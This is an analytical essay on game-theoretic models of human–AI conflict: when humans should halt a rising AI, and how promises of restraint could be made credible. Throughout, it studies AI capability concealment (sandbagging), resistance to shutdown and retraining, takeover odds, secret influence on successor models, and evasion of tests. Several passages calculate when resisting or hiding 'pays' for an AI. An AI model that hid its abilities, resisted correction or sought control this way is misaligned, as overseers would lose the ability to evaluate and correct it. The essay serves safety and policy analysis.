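Let V be the value to the AI of being allowed to continue, η (eta) the probability that an evaluation detects concealment, and ζ (zeta) what it costs the AI to hide its capability. If a highly capable AI shows its strength, humans halt it and it gets nothing. If it hides, it pays ζ and continues with probability 1 − η. It therefore gains by hiding when

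ζ < (1 − η)V.

If V is 10 and evaluations detect concealment 30 per cent of the time, a capable AI hides whenever it must give up less than 7 to do so. Raising the detection rate to 90 per cent lowers that threshold to 1.

Mohseni assumes that humans can't tell which capable AIs are aligned. Suppose 30 per cent are misaligned, and that humans gain 5 from letting an aligned AI continue but lose 20 if it is misaligned. On average, they would lose 2.5 by letting a capable AI continue, so they halt any AI they know to be highly capable. An aligned AI would be halted too, so it has the same reason as a misaligned one to hide its capability. It may even have more reason, because it also values the 5 that humans would gain.

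When an evaluation catches an AI hiding its strength, humans learn that the AI is capable but nothing about its intentions. In the example, 30 per cent of the AIs they catch are misaligned, the same share as among all capable AIs. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

Humans still gain by letting weak-looking AIs continue as long as highly capable AIs are fairly rare. If a weak AI is worth 2 to humans, this holds until about 53 per cent of AIs are highly capable. Above that limit, an evaluation that finds an AI weak no longer reassures humans, and there is no stable outcome in which AIs follow a fixed rule for hiding their capabilities and humans follow a fixed rule for shutting them down. Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden arming has a similar result.

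The claim that concealment is not evidence of hostility holds only if hiding is worthwhile for both hostile and non-hostile AIs. An AI that its developers had successfully trained to be honest might be so averse to deception that it never hid, in which case concealment would be evidence of misalignment.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) report in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that, in evaluations published around the start of 2025, leading models sometimes deceived people or acted to preserve themselves when this served a goal they were pursuing, and some resisted attempts to change their goals. Mohseni adds that researchers can get language models to deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. These findings show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

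### When resistance pays

Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Goldstein argue that the conflict could arise even without a power shift. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, and a court would allow the replacement. If the AI resisted, governments would probably take the company's side. The company therefore benefits from a shutdown, while everyone the AI expects to help enforce the shutdown faces the risk of retaliation.

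Salib and Goldstein model the conflict between humans and an AI as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes shutting down or retraining the AI. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a third of what they would have had in peace. The prospect of later retaliation deters neither side, because Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attack permanently disempowers its victim. But they argue that regular trade could make lasting peace worth more than an attack, if AIs could legally make contracts and own property.

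A legal right not to be shut down may not solve the problem, because humans can't credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI capabilities improve. Threatening punishment also does little to deter the AI, since it already expects humans to shut it down.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the outcome depends heavily on the payoffs. If an attack destroyed more, so that a successful one was worth less than 3,000, peace would be possible between sides that knew its exact value. But if each side had its own slightly inaccurate estimate, Chassang and Padro i Miquel's condition implies that peace would be secure only if the value were below 2,000.

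Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how much reward an AI would give up to escape the threat of shutdown. The AI receives a reward of 1 in every period that it runs, and it can give up some reward once to take control permanently. If its discount factor is 0.99 and humans have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down in each period, cooperating is worth about 50 to it and control is worth 99, so it should resist if that means giving up less than about 49. If the chance of shutdown were a tenth as large, it would give up at most about 8. The threat of shutdown, which is meant to protect humans, therefore also makes resistance worthwhile.

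Saklakov assumes that every attempt to take control succeeds, which makes resistance look much too attractive. If a failed attempt meant immediate shutdown, the same AI would need a better than 51 per cent chance of success for resistance to be worthwhile, even if trying had no other downside.

### The AI's own closing window

AI as a whole may be rising while each model declines. Companies replace their models often, and a model that assists with AI research helps build its own replacement. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that a model with any interest in self-preservation therefore has little reason to speed up progress.

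In Saklakov's model, replacing an AI has the same effect as shutting it down. If the chance that humans retire the AI is 10 per cent in each period instead of 1 per cent, cooperating is worth only about 9 to it. It then gains by trying to take control if its chance of success is above 9 per cent. Like Germany in 1914, it might accept poor odds now because it expects worse ones later.

A model would have less reason to hurry if its successors were likely to pursue its goals. Redwood Research doubts that a model could count on this. Another misaligned model would probably have different goals, especially if the first one cares mainly about itself. A successor might reward the first model for its help, but the two can't agree on terms in advance. The model might try to influence its successor's training, but it would have to do so in secret, and its own developers failed to give it the goals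 they wanted even without that constraint.

Redwood suggests that developers could deliberately change major parts of training from one model to the next, so that misaligned models would be less likely to share goals. This should make it harder for the models to work together, but it also removes a reason for the earlier model to wait.

Models with very little chance of success are not the most likely to attack. Redwood defines an early misaligned AI as one with less than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future, well below the 9 per cent in the example. Such a model might still cause smaller harms, such as writing insecure software or doing poor work on safety research. Its weak position also gives it a reason to make a deal with humans, which is what interests Redwood. The greater danger may come later, from a model that has a modest chance of taking control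 but expects to be replaced soon.

The argument applies only to a model whose goals include continuing to run or extend to what happens after it is gone. If its only goal is to finish its current task, it loses nothing by being replaced next month.

### Where the comparison with rival states breaks down

Humans build AI and supply the chips and electricity it runs on, so they can control its growth in a way that Sparta couldn't control Athens's. Although they are the declining side, they can stop the power shift without fighting, at least while the AI is too weak to resist. A halt would be much less harmful than a preventive war. According to Salib and Goldstein, humans can still reliably control today's systems. Humans might nevertheless let an AI become strong enough to threaten them because they want the benefits, or because no single person or government makes the decision.

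A company that halts its own AI can't be sure its competitors will do the same. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines a leading company with two rivals only a month behind. In an earlier scenario by the same group, the leading company discovers that its best model is misaligned and shuts it down. The new scenario explores what might happen if the model fought back. It shows how little time a leading company might think it has, though as fiction it is not evidence of how a model would behave.

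The AI side may not be a single actor either. Salib and Goldstein think it could be at first, because millions of copies of one system with identical goals might act together. Different systems might find it harder to coordinate. Goldstein cites Schelling's example of twenty people facing one man with six bullets. Together they could overpower him, but they may fail if they can't coordinate. Goldstein suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways, so that they would have the same difficulty. But he doesn't think AIs would need a government to fight a war, since many human wars are civil wars.

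The problem disappears if the AI doesn't mind being shut down. Saklakov shows that an AI with a large enough aversion to seizing power never does so, though this is close to assuming the answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the aim as an AI that neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown and otherwise pursues its objectives. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, explores the stranger idea of making shutdown the AI's main goal. Any AI capable enough to be dangerous could then also switch itself off. Conitzer points out that it might do so destructively, or that its owners might restart it and make the switch harder to reach.

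A well-aligned AI helps only if humans can recognise that it is aligned. In an example from Mohseni's model of concealment, 70 per cent of capable AIs are aligned, yet humans would still halt every AI they identified as capable. In his model of halting, moderate alignment isn't enough, though this result depends partly on his assumption that a more capable AI can always make use of more resources.

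At the other extreme, an AI might be too strong to need a bargain. The bargaining range is only as wide as the fraction of the pie that war would destroy, and Goldstein notes that the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows. If an AI had a 99.9 per cent chance of winning and a war would destroy only a thousandth of the pie, humans could keep at most about 0.2 per cent of it.

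Mohseni argues that the most important factors are how much the AI depends on humans and how much they can harm it. Suppose humans need a third of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI would lose 40 per cent of its output without them, it would do better to leave them that third. If it would lose only 20 per cent, it would do better without them, unless it cared about them or they could threaten it with large enough losses. An AI that no longer needs humans has no reason to attack them if it can get what it wants without taking anything they have. But if its goals always require more land and energy, it could leave them worse off than before just by outbidding them.

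## When humans should halt a rising AI

People who might need to halt an AI also have to decide when. If they wait, they keep its benefits for longer and learn more about how it behaves, but they may no longer be able to halt it.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile. A hostile AI that nobody stops causes humans a loss of 100, and a safe one is worth 5 to them. A halt would stop a hostile AI 95 per cent of the time now but only 70 per cent in a year. If humans wait, they test the AI during the year and halt it if it fails. The test catches 80 per cent of hostile AIs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. Any halt is permanent, and a hostile AI does no harm before the year is over.

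Halting now gives up the benefits of a safe AI, an average loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The halt also fails against one hostile AI in twenty, which adds 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5, for a total of 5.0. If humans wait, the test and the later halt together stop 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent of hostile AIs. The average loss is then 4.4 from the other 44 per cent and 0.45 from false alarms, for a total of 4.85.

| Choice | Later halt works | Test catches | Expected cost |
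|---|---|---|---|
| Halt now | – | – | 5.0 |
| Wait and test | 70% | 80% | 4.85 |
| Wait, but the later halt is less reliable | 60% | 80% | 5.65 |
| Wait, but the AI hides its strength or aims | 70% | 50% | 6.95 |
| Never halt | – | – | 10.0 |

Waiting is only slightly better than halting now, and it becomes the worse choice if the later halt works less than about 68 per cent of the time or if the test catches fewer than about 78 per cent of hostile AIs. This last case matters because, as Mohseni showed, a policy of halting capable AIs gives them a reason to conceal what they can do.

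Whether to wait also depends on the initial estimate of the chance that the AI is hostile. Waiting is better at 8 per cent and worse at 12 per cent, so two people who agree on everything else could reach opposite conclusions.

A shorter wait is easier to justify. If the halt becomes less reliable at a steady rate, it will still work about 89 per cent of the time in three months. A test ready by then would need to catch only about 61 per cent of hostile AIs to justify the wait.

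### How quickly the odds may change

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. The best public models now reach 27 hours, and at that rate they would reach 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in a year.

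Nobody knows how to convert a time horizon into the chance that a halt would work, so the fall from 95 to 70 per cent in the example is a guess. But the growth rate suggests that a year is a long time to wait.

Progress may also be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI is accelerating research at the company that makes the Claude models. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so a government deciding on a halt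 from the public version would have to take much of the argument on trust.

A test helps only if people learn the result in time to act on it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. The company gave a partial public account only at the end of July.

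### Stopping early

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the best-known advocates of an early halt. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the core claim of their book, that humans who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. If the chance of hostility in the example were 90 per cent, the expected loss would be about 40 from waiting and still 5 from halting now, so the quality of the test would hardly matter.

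The researcher Katja Grace makes an argument that does not depend on such pessimism. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that the harm from stopping AI too much would be tiny compared with the harm from stopping it too little. A halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, Grace argues, because people will not forget about AI if it is as useful as its supporters expect.

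Her second point would change the example a good deal. If a mistaken halt lost only a fifth of a safe AI's benefits, halting now would cost 1.4 instead of 5.0. But the danger returns when development resumes, unless people have used the time to reduce it. Suppose safety work during a halt cut the chance of hostility from 10 to 5 per cent. Going ahead with the test would then cost about 2.7 instead of 4.85, so the halt would be worthwhile if it cost less than about 2.2.

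In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small.

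### Stopping late

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is slightly more than 40.

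Waiting may make the launch safer, so he does not conclude that people should launch at once. If people have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5 per cent of them die each year. If the risk is 20 per cent now, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 18 per cent. The optimal delay is longest when safety work progresses fairly slowly, because a short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow.

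Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown. For many settings of his model, the best plan is to finish the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

This conclusion depends on the late pause working. Bostrom assumes in his calculations that a system that is finished but not yet deployed doesn't escape or resist. If a later halt were certain to work in the example above, the loss from waiting would be 2.45, about half the loss from halting now. Advocates of an early halt mostly doubt that assumption. Bostrom also leaves out future generations. He notes that he found in earlier work, which counted them, that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

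A dispute in autumn 2026 centred on a more competitive version of the late halt. The writer Scott Alexander criticised a position he called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), which holds that companies, employees and countries should stop building dangerous AI whether or not others do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reports that Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Alexander's fallback is for the more careful companies to get as far ahead as they can, then use the lead to work on safety and release at the last possible moment. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is equivalent to openly nationalist calls to race, since both rest on the claim that the good side must get there first. Alexander's plan also requires the leader to hold back just as its rivals are catching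 up, when the pressure to release is greatest.

### Carrying on, and rivals who do not stop

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development but calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, though the company has an interest in continuing.

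The economics blogger Nicholas Decker defends continued development more directly in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. He also argues that precautions are expensive, so the leading companies can take them only while they have a lead, and that if they paused, less careful companies would catch up. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

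In the example, this objection is decisive if the rival is careless. Suppose first that there is an even chance that a rival carries on and builds an AI with the same risks and benefits. Half the time the halt changes nothing, and humans face the loss of 10 that comes with never halting. The average loss is 7.5 from halting now and about 7.4 from waiting, so rivals of this kind hardly affect the choice between an early and a late halt. But if the rival is careless and its AI is hostile with probability 20 per cent, the average loss from halting now is 12.5, which is worse than never halting.

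A conditional pause would limit this danger. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading company stop its capability research, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume if the others don't follow. He admits that companies would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals were following, which they are not used to doing.

How much time a company or country can spare is disputed. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that stops alone could soon lose its lead. Countries may have more time. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times China's computing power for AI, an advantage that should matter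 more as AI does more of the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI. The statement did not call for an immediate slowdown.

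### Triggers and waiting periods

People can also decide in advance what evidence would make them halt. In one version of Bostrom's model, researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30 per cent risk has a 30 per cent chance of failing. Under the best policy, they launch soon if the system passes repeatedly and wait if it fails, whereas a fixed launch date can't adjust to the results. But in the example above, the right choice changes at about 10 per cent, and Bostrom points out that such tests can't reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

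OpenAI has a trigger of this kind in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported in July that if a model reaches the framework's Critical level of risk, the company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model would reach that level if, for instance, it could devise and carry out a wholly new attack on a well-defended target without human guidance. The promise is voluntary, and OpenAI decides when the trigger applies. Some safety experts thought its models might already have reached the Critical level.

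Under Amodei's proposal, a company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, even if no one had found the model dangerous. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

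These waits are short compared with the pace of progress. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by about 9 per cent in 14 days and 46 per cent in 60. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers could carry on with the previous model, which was only slightly weaker. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, gets a similar answer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes that six more generations of models remain before humans lose control, so a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days.

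Limiting the computing power used to improve AI capabilities might achieve more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping its share of computing at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration by a year. They doubt that a year would be enough, and would use the time to put a more lasting policy in place.

A waiting period still has some use for testing. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a wait of 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90, since some problems in more capable models take longer to appear. During the wait, a company could use the new model only for safety tests. An auditor could make an exception in an emergency, such as when a company needed a corrected model to counter a harmful one.

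### False alarms

Out of every hundred AIs in the example, the test flags eight hostile ones and nine safe ones, so more than half of the alarms are false. Halting after an alarm is still right, because missing a hostile AI is twenty times as bad as losing a safe one. But repeated testing produces more false alarms: if humans ran the test every month and each result was independent, they would flag about 72 per cent of safe AIs at least once in a year. After several mistakes, they might start to ignore the alarms.

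Short pauses greatly reduce the harm from mistakes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and set up automated monitoring after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

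The Next Web reported that OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold. The two-week pause fits Grace's view that halts tend not to last, though a single case is weak evidence. It shows that a company can choose to stop its own work, but it did not test whether a halt would work against an AI that resisted.

### Growing dependence on AI

A halt may become harder even if the AI never resists, because people come to rely on it. A hospital or bank that has replaced its older systems would lose more from a shutdown than it would have lost by never adopting AI. If a false alarm a year from now caused a loss of 15 instead of 5, the loss from waiting in the example would be 5.75, and halting now would be the better choice.

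Dependence could also make the people in charge less willing to act. Anthropic sold shares to the public less than two weeks before Amodei announced the 14-day wait. He recommends 60 to 90 days, and BNN Bloomberg attributes the shorter wait partly to pressure from investors. A company with more customers and larger debts will probably face more of that pressure.

A halt to development avoids much of this problem, since existing services can keep running. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share of computing used to improve capabilities falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. That would make an early halt easier to accept, but it would also make society more reliant on the models already in use. If one of those later proved hostile, shutting it down would do more harm than before.

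## Ways to make promises of restraint credible

A rising side can back a promise of restraint by limiting how strong it becomes, letting its opponent see what it is building, giving someone else the power to punish it, or arranging to lose more by breaking its word than it would gain. States that gave up weapons and rulers who shared power with a council used versions of these remedies. Most real promises are far from binding, and even a perfectly binding one may disappoint, as the experiment in Nanjing showed.

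### How the United States might reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. They present reassuring rivals as in the country's own interest, because even a war it would probably win could do it enormous harm.

Governments often show their intentions by making a large sacrifice, but this works badly for promises of restraint. A government that secretly plans to dominate its rivals gains even more from avoiding a preventive attack than a restrained one does. It would therefore sacrifice at least as much to look harmless, so its rivals could not tell from the sacrifice which kind of government they faced.

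A pledge is more credible if breaking it brings a penalty. In Patell and Guest's model, the penalty has to be at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain from domination. If that gain is 100 and the penalty of a ruined reputation is 30, rivals should expect the government to break its word. The real penalty might be smaller still, because a dominant state can safely ignore other countries' opinions and American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a rival.

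Governments also change. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive by the time it has the advantage. Let c be what a preventive war would cost the rival, and V what the rival would lose if the United States exploited its lead. The rival holds back only if

p ≤ c/V.

If c is 20 and V is 100, the rival attacks once it thinks such a change is more than 20 per cent likely.

No single measure overcomes both problems, so Patell and Guest suggest combining several. The table shows how the United States might evade some of these measures.

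| Measure | How the United States could cheat | Who might notice | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law requiring Congress to approve a first strike | Act covertly, or call the strike too limited to count | Congress, perhaps only afterwards | Political damage |
| AI models that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty | Retrain the model, or build another in secret | Rivals, if they can inspect models and track chips | Rivals again consider attacking |
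| AI chips kept in another country | Take them back by force | The host country | The host seizes or destroys the chips |
| Weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks | Fake an attack, or keep enough ordinary weapons | Inspectors | Rivals again consider attacking |
| A switch that cuts power to military data centres after a first strike | Build replacements outside the scheme | Inspectors, for the replacements, and sensors, for the strike | The data centres lose power |

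The first measure is the most familiar, but it has large gaps. Government lawyers have argued that American air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not amount to hostilities, and that those on Syria in 2018 did not amount to war. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation over combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A quick strike by AI-controlled weapons might meet neither condition.

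Developers can't yet make an AI model refuse requests reliably, and anyone who has its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove its refusals. A model that won't design weapons might still do research that people turn into weapons, or help to build a successor without the restriction. Developers could try to pass the restriction on to every later model, but if nobody could remove it, mistakes would also be harder to correct.

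Keeping chips abroad looks more practical, since American companies could go on using them remotely. The United States would never need the chips back, so it could not wait for their return before attacking. Deciding how many chips would be enough is much harder, because a loss that seems huge today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer.

Defensive weapons depend on sensors that neither side can fool. A missile that switches itself off over a rival's territory only has to detect its location, whereas one that never strikes first has to determine who started a war. An automatic penalty is vulnerable to deception by the rival, which could gain by faking an American attack. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a milder automatic penalty. After a complaint of serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

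Some reassurances could also cause alarm. For example, new oversight rules for secret AI weapons might lead rivals to think that such weapons were on the way.

### Why uncertainty helps

In the hardest case, a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and expects it to use that advantage. Patell and Guest doubt that anything short of major policy changes and technical breakthroughs would reassure such a rival. They think restraint is more promising in practice because real governments will be much less certain.

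Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80 per cent chance that it would then use it. Multiplied together, these give a 24 per cent chance of domination, which is above the 20 per cent threshold in the earlier example. If reassurance lowers the chance of use to 60 per cent, the chance of domination falls to 18 per cent and the rival holds back. If the rival were certain of the first two points, reassurance would have to lower the chance of use from 80 to 20 per cent.

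Reassurance may also only need to last until the rival catches up. But as AI improves, rivals may become more certain that a decisive advantage is possible and more certain who will have it. Reassurance would then get harder just as it became more important, which is a reason to start early on measures that take years to develop.

### Limits, measurement and votes for AI

In the case of AI, humans are the declining side, but they still control how fast the rising side grows. Goldstein proposes limiting the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. This plan doesn't require the AI to promise anything, so companies and governments are the ones likely to cheat. Regulators might notice a large new data centre but miss a better algorithm, and once one company was known to be cheating, the others would have less reason to comply.

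In the worked example, a rise in the AI's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.35 would not make humans attack, whoever set the later terms. But a cap that allowed a rise of that size every year would only postpone the problem, so limiting the speed of the rise is useful mainly because it gives people time to put other safeguards in place.

Goldstein would also invest in tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, war games involving AI systems, and research on how the systems work internally. Better measurement would make a cap easier to enforce. An AI could still deliberately do badly on the tests, and evaluators might not notice.

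Other proposals would give AI systems something to lose. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing a list of what each side would destroy in return for each attack. The list might match a human city with a particular group of computers. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. But a territory with its own power supply and data centres would also make the AI systems stronger, and an AI with copies elsewhere might not care much about losing it.

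Goldstein's most ambitious proposal is to make AI systems citizens of existing democracies or to found a democratic AI state, because democracies have almost never fought one another. This evidence comes entirely from human governments, and it is unclear whether it applies to voters who can copy themselves. An AI that could make a million copies of itself could also cast a million votes, and other citizens would notice only if someone could tell the copies apart. Salib and Goldstein are more cautious about political rights. They point out that foreign companies and non-citizen residents can trade safely in the United States without full political rights, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of the trade.

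### Contracts as a reason to keep the peace

In Salib and Goldstein's game, a one-sided attack gives the attacker 5,000, peace gives each side 3,000, and a mutual attack gives each side 1,000. They first consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make an AI work for them almost all the time, but they would have to treat it somewhat better. In the example, this arrangement is worth 1,500 to the AI and 3,500 to humans. The AI prefers obeying to fighting, which would give it only 1,000, and humans prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone, which would give them 3,000.

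This peace is fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would work. The peace also depends on humans continuing to exploit the AI, because if they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. An AI might trade a cancer treatment for computing power. Without a court, each side does best to take what the other provides and give nothing in return, so they don't trade. In one of their examples, a court that punishes cheating raises each side's payoff from 1 to 3.

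No court could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because the victim of a breach could not sue afterwards. But ordinary contracts can make an attack less attractive. Suppose trade adds 250 to each side's payoff in every period, and δ is 0.9. The trade is worth 2,500 today and raises the value of peace to 5,500, which is more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

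Peace is still not guaranteed, because a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. With these numbers, the AI should hold back only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below one in three. If trade added 500 per period, that threshold would rise to three in four. Salib and Goldstein think granting these rights could also reassure AIs by showing that humans intend to cooperate.

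They would withhold some other rights. An AI with a right to improve itself could quickly shift the balance of power, and one with an unlimited right to copy itself could do the same by multiplying. A broad right to privacy would let an AI develop dangerous abilities unnoticed.

### When trade is no longer enough

An AI will respect contract rights only while it gains enough from trade or fears a penalty. In the example, an attack is worth more than peace once trade adds less than 200 per period. Mohseni expects the gains from trade to disappear as AI stops depending on human labour, and the AI would then have no reason to respect the rights that made trade possible.

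Salib and Goldstein answer that trade between humans and AIs could last much longer than people expect. An AI that was better than humans at everything might still pay them to maintain its computers, if doing the maintenance itself would take time from more valuable work. They accept that contract rights would do little good if trading with humans stopped being worthwhile for AIs.

The answer shows that humans might still have work, but not that they would be as well off as before. Mohseni adds that competition among humans could keep their earnings low. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they will undercut one another until each earns no more than it would without a deal. A group that controlled all the advanced chips could demand much better terms, but everyone else would have to rely on that group's goodwill.

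The threat of a penalty also weakens as an AI's potential output grows. In the earlier example, an AI that would lose only 20 per cent of its output without humans had no reason to leave them a third of all resources, the share they need. If humans can also destroy another 20 per cent in a conflict, the AI would lose 40 per cent in total, so it does better to share. If its potential output grows tenfold but humans can still destroy only the same absolute amount, that part of the loss falls to 2 per cent. The total is then 22 per cent, which is less than a third, so the AI no longer does better by sharing.

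### Why an AI should believe humans

Humans are the stronger side for now, so an AI that makes a deal with them has to trust their promises first. Suppose a developer asks a model to admit that it has goals its training was meant to remove. Admitting this would leave the model worse off by 3 units, because the developer could then retrain it. In return, the developer promises a reward that would make the model better off by 10 units. The model should accept only if it thinks the developer is more than 30 per cent likely to keep the promise.

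The model has several reasons to doubt the developer's offer of a reward for an admission. Developers often test models with invented situations, so a real offer may look like another test. Once the developer has the admission, it gains little by paying the reward. Existing law doesn't let the model sue, and the model may no longer be running when the reward is due, in which case it would not find out if the developer cheated.

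Salib and Goldstein add that generous promises can be especially hard to believe. A right not to be deleted or exploited helps an AI only by making humans worse off, so the more the right is worth to the AI, the more humans would gain by taking it away. Trade gives humans a reason to keep their promises, because it benefits them too.

A developer could make its offers more believable by reserving a particular statement for real offers and never using it in a test. Outside auditors with access to the developer's records could check that it kept this rule. A single lie could ruin the arrangement, because later models might learn of it from their training data.

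The developer could also give money in advance to an independent trustee, with instructions to spend it on something the model had chosen if the model kept its side of the deal. The contract would be between the developer and the trustee, so a court could enforce it even if the law gave AIs no rights. The developer could still put pressure on the trustee or dispute whether the model had done its part, but people outside the company could notice and object.

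These methods suit small, quick deals. They help much less with a promise to give AIs a share of resources for decades, because a later government could change the law.

### Building commitment devices before humans need them

An AI might eventually be able to make credible promises that humans can't. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni considers AIs that bargain with each other after proving what they have committed to do. Tools that reveal a model's inner workings might let others verify its promises. An AI could also hand its decisions to a successor trained to bargain in a particular way, or promise to share resources only if it could confirm that the other AI would do the same.

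DiGiovanni assumes that these commitments are fully believable, so the model doesn't show that anyone can build the tools. The tools could also make conflict more likely. If one AI bound itself to demand half of a resource and another bound itself to demand 70 per cent, neither could back down.

Mohseni advises people to build devices that commit AI to future terms, and to do so while humans can still halt its development. Humans have to bargain with the AI over the terms of any such device, and they will get worse terms once the AI is stronger. Before then, they can block a more capable system until they have a way to hold it to its promises. The device would have to keep working against a system that might be much cleverer than the people who designed the device.

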